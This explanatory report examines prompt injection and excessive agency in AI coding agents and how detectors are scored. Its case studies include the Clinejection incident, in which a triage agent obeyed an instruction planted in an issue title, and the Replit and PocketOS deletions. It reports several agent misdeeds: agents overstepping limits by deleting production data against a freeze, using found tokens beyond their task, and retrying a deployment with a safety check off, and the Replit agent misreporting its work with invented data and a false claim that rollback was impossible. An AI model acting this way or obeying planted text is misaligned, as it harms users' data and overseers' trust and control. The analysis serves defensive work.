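# Prompt injection and excessive agency in AI coding agents: what detection tools catch and miss

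## How coding agents go wrong, and how detectors are scored

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code and run commands until it has finished a software task. Examples include Cline, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They often run on a developer's own machine, where they can access the developer's files, passwords and company systems.

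A coding agent can do harm when an attacker plants instructions in a web page or bug report and the agent, reading them while it works, follows them as if its user had written them. This is called prompt injection. An agent can also do harm without an attacker because it had more access or freedom than the job needed, a weakness known as excessive agency. Several kinds of product claim to detect one or both. Judging those claims takes some knowledge of what happens inside an agent during a task and a little arithmetic about error rates.

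### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows an example request through Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that runs on the user's computer. In the example, a developer asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README.

The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt. The prompt is a list of items that includes general instructions and descriptions of the tools the model may call: a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search, and whatever the user has added. Another message explains which folders Codex may write to and when it needs permission. The developer's request comes last.

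The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to carry out one action. Here the model first outputs a tool call for a shell command that prints the README. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can then request an edit, and the cycle continues until it produces a final answer instead of another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of rounds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

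A command that the agent proposes may need approval before it runs. Anthropic lists "permission gating" among the harness's jobs, along with file access and shell execution. The user can approve each command by hand, a fixed list can allow some commands automatically, or a second model can decide. Codex also runs its shell in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can touch and whether it can reach the network. Codex does not sandbox tools that users add through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent over a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The makers of those tools have to supply their own guardrails.

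Each new prompt in this loop contains the whole previous prompt, unchanged, so that OpenAI can reuse earlier computation. A hostile sentence that the agent read in round three is therefore still in the prompt in round ninety, when the agent may be working on something much more sensitive. Codex condenses the conversation only when it grows too long for the model, and a planted instruction could survive the condensing.

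### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers solved an older version of this problem in databases by sending the query and the customer's input separately, so that nothing the customer types can run as a command. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains that a language model instead receives its standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software splits text. There is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and the rest as data.

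The harness does attach labels. In Codex, every message has a role, and the roles are ranked in this order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But the labels are just more input to the model. Training can teach a model to respect them most of the time, but no mechanism forces it to.

Having the agent ignore every instruction it finds in a file would not help either, because a README often contains instructions the agent should follow, such as how to run the tests. A request for the developer's passwords can appear in the same file, phrased in the same way. The difference is whether the user would want the agent to do it, and the text alone may not be enough to tell.

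The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, distinguishes two forms of prompt injection in *LLM01*. In direct injection, a malicious user overrides or extracts the system's instructions. In indirect injection, the model accepts input from an outside source that an attacker controls. The indirect form matters far more for coding agents, because the user is usually the person with the most to lose. An indirect injection can arrive in a bug report, a web page, a library's documentation or the output of a tool. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, sketches a case in which an attacker tampers with the data behind a GitHub tool. The tool's output then suggests follow-up steps, which the agent mistakes for part of the workflow and carries out with its own valid credentials.

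### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition applies whether an attack or an ordinary error caused that output. OWASP names three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

Functionality means what an agent's tools can do. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents in a repository and installs a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. OWASP also advises against open-ended tools such as a shell and prefers narrow ones, such as a tool that only writes files. Coding agents can't easily follow this advice. Codex's default tool is a shell, and an agent that could not run commands could hardly build or test anything. By OWASP's standard, then,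 most coding agents have excessive functionality as installed, so their safety depends more on the other two limits.

A tool has the permissions of the account it uses. An extension meant only to read data may log in to a database with an account that can also insert, update and delete. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes a developer's assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token, a kind of password for programs, so that it can manage repository settings. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that should have had fewer rights. An attacker can then make a private repository public, or delete it, by sending a request to the second agent.

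Autonomy is excessive when nobody checks a high-impact action before it happens. OWASP describes an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. A coding equivalent would be an agent that releases code to customers or drops a database table without approval.

An invented example shows how the two problems relate. An agent is working on a failing test, using an account that can delete records in the company's live database. With no attacker involved, it wrongly concludes that old records cause the failure and deletes them. In a second version, the agent judges the test correctly, but it follows an instruction that a stranger planted in a bug report and deletes the same records. A read-only account would have prevented both deletions, although an attacker might still have copied data out.

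In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved, but according to OWASP, as reported by Help Net Security, an attacker using prompt injection would have exploited the same permissions that made the accident possible.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A malicious message instructs it to search the inbox and forward what it finds. An email tool without a send function, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" would have stopped the theft, but not the injection itself.

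The developer and writer Simon Willison describes the same relationship with a rule of thumb he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally can leak the data after a single injected prompt. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns this into a limit, letting an agent have two of the three properties without human approval but requiring a person in the loop for all three. A coding agent that works on private source code, reads strangers' bug reports and has network access has all three. The trifecta describes data theft, though, and an agent can delete a database without untrusted content or a channel to the outside.

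### What OWASP's 2026 figures count

Help Net Security calls coding agents "the epicenter" of the trouble, citing OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026. The report found that 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents. That 53% is a share of projects, not of attacks or losses. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* says the survey uses GitHub data as of April 2026.

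OWASP also counted security advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw in a piece of software. The workflow platform n8n had 57, Claude Code 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11. Claude Code and Roo-Code, the coding agents in that top five, account for 33 of its 118 advisories, or 28%. Cybersecurity News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026) also lists 11 published flaws for Cline. An advisory records a known flaw, which may never have hurt anyone. VPN Central also notes that advisory counts seem to follow a project's popularity and community activity, not only its autonomy. The June figures support the view that coding agents make up a large part of agent software and of its known flaws, but they don't measure how often anyone attacks a coding agent.

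In August 2026 OWASP published a separate ranking of risks for all applications built on language models, which draws partly on incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. A vote among practitioners made up three-quarters of each risk's score, and the incident data made up the rest. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and the vote and the incident data gave similar results for it. Prompt injection stayed first only because of the vote, since it would have fallen out of the top ten on incident counts alone.

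OWASP attributes the low count of recorded prompt injection incidents to teams defending hard against injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or were recorded under their consequences, such as leaked data. We can't tell from the incident data which of these explanations apply, but excessive agency is better documented there than prompt injection.

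### Four places for a detector

A detector can examine packages before installation, the text an agent reads, the action the agent proposes, or what the agent's processes do on the machine, but examining only one of these won't show everything.

**Packages before installation.** A scanner can inspect an MCP server, a code library or a skill (an installable bundle of instructions and scripts that extends an agent) before the developer adds it, but it checks the files only as they are at that time. Help Net Security describes an MCP server called postmark-mcp whose makers shipped fifteen clean versions before adding one line that sent data out. Scanning any of those fifteen would have found nothing. Malicious versions can also spread quickly. In March 2026, users downloaded backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks, nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were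 on the Python package index. A scan of an MCP server can become outdated even within a session because, as Bolin points out, these servers can change their list of tools while the agent is running. Package scans also don't cover material the agent reads later, such as bug reports.

**Text the agent reads.** An injection classifier is a model that classifies text by whether it contains planted instructions. It can screen a tool's output before it enters the prompt, stopping an attack before it reaches the agent's model. It works without access to the agent's next action, and often without the user's request, which is what separates a legitimate instruction in a README from a hostile one. It also can't detect harm the agent causes by accident, because there is no planted text to flag.

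**The proposed action.** A permission checker is a model that allows or blocks each tool call in place of a human approver. It can stop both injected and overreaching agents, because either must act before it can do damage. But the same deletion could be what the user wanted or a disaster, so the checker needs good information about what the user authorised. The text of a call may also reveal little about its effect. For example, a command of a few words can start a test suite whose scripts run to thousands of lines. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, exposed a related weakness in fixed approval lists. An attacker could corrupt the environment in which commands ran, so that commands on the list did something else and Cursor still approved them automatically.

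**Running processes.** A runtime monitor watches which files the agent's processes open, which programs they start and which connections they make. It can catch what a script does even if the command that started it looked harmless. It is less able to identify a process's purpose. A process that reads a key and opens a network connection may be stealing the key or publishing the software as the user requested. Damage that happens elsewhere is also hard to recognise from the developer's machine. When an agent tells a cloud service to delete a disk, the local trace is one outgoing request among many. OWASP lists logging and monitoring among the measures that limit damage but don't prevent it. A monitor that can also block actions can prevent damage if it recognises the harmful act in time.

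### Error rates and the base rate

A detector can fail in two directions. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful items it lets through. Vendors more often quote *recall*, the share it catches, which is one minus the miss rate. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it flags or blocks. Neither number answers the question a developer has when an alert appears, namely how likely the alert is to be right. That number is *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the detector and also on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful:

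precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all items that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it flags by mistake.

Take a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and suppose that one item in 1,000 is harmful. The formula gives 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. The same case looks like this over 100,000 items:

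| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

More than ten of every eleven alerts are false. Catching every harmful item would still bring precision to only 9.1%, so a large improvement requires fewer false alarms. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless item in 1,050, a tenth of its current rate. If harmful items were even rarer, at one in 100,000, only about one in 1,050 of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

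Precision measured on a test set can therefore mislead. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same detector scores 99% precision because harmful items make up a larger share of the set. Accuracy can also mislead, because if one item in 1,000 is harmful, a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

Small error rates add up when an agent makes many tool calls. If a checker wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls and a task takes 100 calls, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Similarly, if a detector misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. These figures are rough because real errors tend to cluster, but they show why an error rate per item is a poor guide to how often a detector will fail over a day's work.

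Recall also applies only to what the detector examines. *Coverage* is the share of an agent's inputs and actions that pass through the detector. If half of the harmful items bypass it, a detector with 95% recall catches only 47.5% of all harmful items. Some tests instead report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. An injection that a classifier misses can still fail if the model ignores it or the agent's account lacks the necessary permissions. A buyer therefore cannot rank one product's miss rate against another's attack success rate.

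## The Cline compromise of February 2026

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of the open-source coding agent Cline on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. The credential had probably leaked around the end of January, after an AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports followed instructions a stranger had put in a report's title.

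Security researchers call the incident Clinejection. It did little damage, but it is unusually well documented.

### Who knew what, and when

Cline added the sorting, or triage, agent on 21 December 2025. It ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and used Anthropic's Claude to respond to each new issue (a bug report or request). Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue on a public project.

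In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the weakness within days. Khan reported it privately through GitHub and by email on 1 January, tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

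By then someone else had already attacked Cline. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found a deleted issue with an instruction planted in its title in a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue dated from 28 January (UTC), 12 days before Khan's disclosure. Khan had been testing the attack on a copy of Cline's repository and confirmed to Bargury that this copy had been public. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method there. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after disclosure, but that is only when the altered package appeared.

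Khan also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. Khan had written and released a tool for tampering with GitHub's stored build files, and the failures matched the traces it leaves. This is good circumstantial evidence, but not proof, of how the thief got the credential. The attacker deleted the attack script, and Bargury could not recover it. Khan calls the triage agent only "the most obvious path". Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains what an attacker could have done at each stage but cites no logs showing that it happened.

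On 9 February, Cline began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked an npm management page, which showed no active tokens for the organisation. On 10 February, an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, but the exposed npm token still worked, and someone used it six days later to publish the release.

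### What the altered package did

According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the advisory's entry in a public vulnerability database, the altered version, 2.3.0, appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

Cline compared the package with the previous release and found that only one file had changed. The file had a new version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, which npm ran automatically after installing the package. The Cline program was byte-for-byte identical. Cline's VS Code and JetBrains extensions were unaffected, and its audit of everything published since 21 December found no other unauthorised release.

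The severity of the attack depends partly on one's view of OpenClaw, a legitimate program that can run commands and read files on the user's machine. Cline says the release delivered "no malicious code", and the advisory rates the severity as low. A second database entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists the same release as malicious code. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, written for the security company StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) warns of a persistent backdoor because OpenClaw can run a background service that survives restarts. But Plate (2026), who works for the security company Endor Labs, points out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the altered package neither installed nor started that service. Plate thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script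 fetched the latest version.

Bargury likewise thinks the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. A day earlier, the same account had tried a different attack on a test repository that New Relic had set up for bug-bounty hunters. That motive would explain why the attacker chose a harmless program, but it remains a guess because nobody has identified the attacker.

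The figure of 4,000 compromised machines is also uncertain. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, which grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reported as 4,000 machines. The number of machines may be lower, because build servers often download the same package repeatedly, or higher, because a company's internal mirror can pass one download on to many machines. The download count is close to Cline's normal traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Some of the installations succeeded, since Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

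### How an issue title led to the publishing credentials

Anthropic's software for running Claude in GitHub Actions responds by default only to people with write access to the repository. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found explicit limits on who could start the AI in only 21 of the 1,033 comparable add-ons it examined. Cline switched off Anthropic's limit so that any GitHub user could trigger the agent. Anthropic's guide to the software, *Security* (2025), had marked that setting "RISKY" a month earlier and reserved it for jobs with "extremely limited permissions".

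A triage agent has to read text written by strangers, so some exposure to prompt injection was unavoidable. Cline made the mistake of inserting issue titles directly into the prompt, among the maintainers' own instructions. It also gave the agent a shell and tools for writing and editing files, although sorting issues only requires reading files and perhaps posting a comment or adding a label.

The planted title made installing a package look like part of the task. When Khan tried a similar title on the copied repository, Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt. The agent accepted a stranger's claim that it needed the package. npm then ran a script inside the package that the model had no chance to inspect. The attacker's code was then running on the machine, so the attack no longer depended on persuading a model. Cline called the setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user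 shell access".

Cline had restricted the job's GitHub permissions so that it could read the repository and write to issues but not push code. The only secret an attacker could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. However, every job on a project's main branch can write to the GitHub Actions cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. Cline's nightly release job loaded software libraries from this cache, so an attacker could run code inside the release job by replacing those libraries with altered ones.

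The release job trusted cached files that the far less privileged triage job could change. The triage job didn't need to write to that cache, and the release job used it only to save a few minutes. Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions, but the agent could still affect a release through the cache.

The nightly job held tokens for npm and for two extension marketplaces. Cline used them to publish test versions, but they also worked for production releases, because npm ties a token to a package, the marketplaces tie theirs to a publisher, and Cline used the same package and publisher for both. A separate package name for test versions, with its own token, would have kept the theft from affecting most users. Cline told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval, but someone who held the token could publish without going through that process.

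Cline didn't need the long-lived npm token, because it had already set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a particular GitHub job using a short-lived credential. (grith states that Cline wasn't using trusted publishing at the time, but the metadata that Plate and Likhith reproduce shows that it was.) Plate infers from the package's metadata that Cline had also left the older, token-based route open. npm therefore accepted the stolen token as sufficient proof that the release came from Cline. Developers trusted the package because of its name, and npm ran its installation script with their privileges.

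Prompt injection gave the attacker control of the agent, and excessive agency made that control useful. If the agent had only had tools for reading and labelling issues, the same issue title could have done no worse than make it mislabel one. But most of the steps leading to the credentials did not involve a language model, and a model that resisted every injection would not have fixed the shared cache or the tokens' excessive permissions.

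### Where a detector could have seen the attack

The table shows what each kind of detector could have examined at each stage if someone had installed it there. A dash means it would have had nothing relevant to examine.

| Stage | Package scanner | Injection classifier | Permission checker | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the issue title | – | The planted instruction | – | – |
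| Agent installs the attacker's package | The package's script, if the scanner covers what agents install | – | An install command during a triage task | The script's downloads and connections |
| Altered files reach the release job | – | – | – | Unusual cache activity, then credentials leaving the machine |
| Attacker publishes version 2.3.0 | A new script and a change of publisher | – | – | – |
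| Developers install it | The same signs, if the scan comes first | – | The install command, if an agent proposes it | npm installing a second program |

An injection classifier could have checked the instruction only when the issue title arrived. It might have caught it, but honest bug reports also contain installation commands. A permission checker would have had more to go on if its input included the agent's task, which was to sort issues and gave no reason to install anything. Without that context, the command would have looked routine, and its address resembled that of Cline's own repository.

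After that command, the attack no longer depended on the text or the agent's proposed actions. Snyk, which sells a scanner for prompt injections, concedes that such a scanner "won't catch cache poisoning". A runtime monitor could have followed the attack further if it ran on GitHub's temporary machines as well as on developers' laptops. It would also have had to distinguish the attacker's use of the cache from normal builds. The theft left visible traces in Cline's release logs, and Khan, who had been checking the logs by hand, reported them.

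Checking the file that configured the job could also have revealed the weakness before any attack. Wang and colleagues built a tool that traces whether strangers' text can reach an AI agent in such files. It flagged 519 cases in 13,392 workflows, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Precision does not account for vulnerable files the tool missed, and the researchers left cache poisoning out of scope. Still, the tool looks for the mistake that Cline made first, which was to insert a stranger's title directly into the prompt.

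### What security companies detected, and what they advertised

The documented detections came only after the altered package was public. StepSecurity says its monitoring system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. An ordinary user account had published it, while earlier releases had come from Cline's automated GitHub job. The release also contained the new installation script and lacked the usual provenance attestation, a signed record of which source code and build job produced a package. Endor Labs also says its system detected the package from these changes, but Plate gives no time for the alert.

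If downloads arrived evenly, only about 120 of the 4,000 came before StepSecurity's alert. The rest came afterwards, because the package stayed on npm after the alert. An early alert protects only users whose own software acts on it.

StepSecurity also promotes a check that rejects any package version less than two days old. It would have worked against the Cline release, which was live for eight hours, and it requires no judgement about whether a package is malicious. But it applies only to proposed changes to a project's code, so it would not have stopped a developer from installing Cline directly on a laptop. StepSecurity's evidence for its runtime monitor comes from an earlier attack on different packages, not from Cline's triage or release jobs.

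Other claims have less evidence. Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, recommends a scanner that checks MCP servers and skills for planted instructions. The weakness here was in a GitHub job's configuration, and Snyk does not show that the scanner detects it. grith writes that its product "catches this class of attack" by checking each operation that a program requests from the operating system. The product had not yet launched, and grith reports no test of it on this attack. Such a tool could have blocked the script if its rules prohibited the right connections, but it is difficult to write those rules without breaking ordinary builds.

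### What Cline changed

Cline responded mostly by removing access. It removed the AI triage jobs and said that any future automation would be read-only, without a shell. It stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also revoked the old tokens and disabled token-based publishing to npm, so new versions can come only from its GitHub release jobs. Each of these changes blocks part of the attack route even if the next malicious title goes undetected.

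Cline also now requires staff to test that a replaced credential has stopped working, instead of relying on a management page. The company said it was still working on deadlines for answering vulnerability reports, monitoring of its security inbox, and outside audits of its build systems.

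## Deleted databases and borrowed credentials: harm without an attacker

The Cline attack depended on a planted instruction. Coding agents have also deleted live data and used other people's credentials without reading anything malicious. In one case, the user had told the agent not to change anything.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an application on Replit, a browser-based platform whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The Stack reports that the agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin posted about the project every day, at first with delight. By 17 July he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe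 coding*.

Lemkin imposed a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, and Lemkin posted about the loss on 18 July. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had seen empty query results, "panicked instead of thinking" and run commands without permission. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation, and "panicked" may not describe anything that happened inside the model. The Stack also points out that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts. Reports differ even on the best-known detail, that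 Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects the warnings to the freeze, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions them after a complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked. SaaStr describes the false claim as an attempt at concealment, but Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, so it may have been wrong. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the mistake was relying on the agent's report without challenging it. If he had kept believing it, he could have lost the data permanently.

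Replit had given the application a single database for both development and live use, so the agent needed no special access to reach customer data. SaaStr says it had not realised the database was shared. Replit also had no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's instruction was only text in the prompt. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, documentation access for the agent, and a planning-only mode for discussing changes without risking code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation first appeared as a beta feature. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure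 of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes the application and approves them. The agent can no longer remove production data alone, but data could still be lost if a user carelessly approves a change.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when it came across a credential that didn't match.

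The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume that held PocketOS's production data at its cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that Railway would accept and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway a single request, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

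The agent had standing instructions not to guess, and not to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, so the second rule did not literally cover a request to a cloud provider. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. As with Replit, the agent produced this explanation on request, although it fits the sequence of events.

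Customers arrived the next morning to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage.

Crane published this account before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway published its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after it had recovered all the data. Crane believed the deletion had also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

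Crane also writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to one project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. A narrower token might not have saved the database, because a token for managing the live service's domains has to work in the live environment, and the project tokens Abdelwahab describes don't limit which operations can be performed there.

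Railway's main change was to delay deletions requested through its API by 48 hours so that users can undo them. Its website already had this delay, but API requests took effect immediately. If Railway had made the change earlier, Crane could have reversed the agent's deletion.

### Anthropic's log and the four causes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are lines of work stored on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster. A third attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

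Anthropic also adapts some entries into short scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent finds the remote branches that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the cluster job with the most similar name, which could belong to a colleague. In a third, the agent fails a safety check while deploying software and tries again with the check switched off.

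Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. An *overeager* agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. An agent makes an *honest mistake* when it misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test resource. The other two reasons are prompt injection and a *misaligned* model, which pursues its own goal. Anthropic said it did not currently see misalignment in practice.

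Overeagerness and honest mistakes are hard to separate in real incidents. Anthropic attributes all three log entries to overeagerness, but an agent that runs a migration against the wrong database could equally have mistaken it for a test copy. PocketOS's agent seems to have been both overeager in searching for a token and deleting a volume nobody had mentioned, and mistaken about what the volume contained. The Replit agent broke an explicit prohibition, which looks like overeagerness, but we can't tell from the public record whether the model had lost track of the freeze.

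Some cases are closer to pure mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is about an agent that mishandled links between folders.

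It is unclear how common these incidents are. Anthropic published its examples without dates or totals. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm with no attacker involved, but Cyera is a security company that sells a product for controlling agents, and a count of known cases doesn't give a rate without the number of tasks that went well.

### Using a credential the agent found

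Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a test website. The agent's login fails, so it searches the machine's configuration files, finds a token that works, updates the website and reports success. The developer authorised the task and got the result they wanted, and nothing broke. Did the agent do anything wrong?

There is a case for saying no, because the developer gave the agent access to those files and coding agents routinely use credentials they find in a project. An application's settings may contain a database password so that software working on the application can use it. An agent that stopped to ask about every such password would be tiresome.

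But a credential is issued to a particular person or program for a specific purpose, and being able to read it doesn't give an agent permission to use it. The token in this example might belong to a colleague, or it might allow far more than the task needs, as the one at PocketOS did. The developer asked for an updated website and never authorized the agent to use another login. Anthropic treats even searching for credentials as out of bounds, since the ones an agent finds could be meant for a different task. This seems right as a default, because the agent usually can't tell from a token what it controls and can ask the developer in one sentence.

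Anthropic documented real cases of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that PocketOS's agent later used. Papirus retells some of them in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*. In one, the model lacked a login, found another person's access token and used it without asking. In another, it used a Slack token from the machine to send a message from the user's account. Papirus mentions no damage in either case, but both actions were out of scope, so a developer who counts only damaging incidents will miss most of the warning signs.

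In the website example, the agent could have run the same command for any of the four causes. It was overeager if it identified the token as meant for something else and used it anyway. If it took the token to be the project's own, it made an honest mistake. A note planted in the project's files could have pointed it to the token, which would make this an injection, and a misaligned model might have been securing access for later use. Anthropic says the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. Blocking prevents harm, but investigators still need to know the cause, because removing a planted note does not correct an overeager model.

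### Why an injection classifier finds nothing

By the available accounts, Replit's agent had read its user's requests and some empty query results. PocketOS's agent had read an error and a file with a token in it. An injection classifier with perfect recall would have passed all of this, and correctly, because none of it was an attack. Making the classifier more sensitive would only have produced false alarms. (A scanner that looks for stored passwords might have found the token at PocketOS, but that is a different product, and it would have flagged the token whether or not an agent was about to misuse it.)

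The evidence of trouble is a mismatch between what the user said and what the agent is about to do. At Replit, Lemkin had forbidden changes, but the agent was about to delete a database. At PocketOS, no request mentioned deletion. A detector that saw both the conversation and the command would have had a good chance of catching either problem.

"Clean up old branches" is much harder to judge. Deleting remote branches is one reasonable reading, and whether it is correct depends on what the user intended but never typed. Anthropic built a permission checker for Claude Code in response to incidents like these. Such a checker has to judge whether the user consented to an action, which an injection classifier never has to do.

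### Were these ordinary access-control errors?

In December 2025, a disruption affected a single Amazon Web Services product in one region. The Financial Times blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, for the disruption, which Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes as an outage. Amazon replied, according to GeekWire, that the cause was "a misconfigured role", which could have led to the same problem with any tool or with manual work. Gizmodo countered that a person could have made the error, but an agent did. Both claims can be true, since Amazon explains why the action was possible and Gizmodo points out what took it. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which restrains both people and agents. On Amazon's account, then, the incident was largely an access-control failure that was not specific to AI.

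It also holds for the attempted migrations in Anthropic's log, which would have failed if the agent's account had lacked permission to change the production database. At Replit, separate databases would have saved the data whatever the agent did. But they would not have enforced the code freeze, and the agent's disregard of a plain instruction would still have been a fault.

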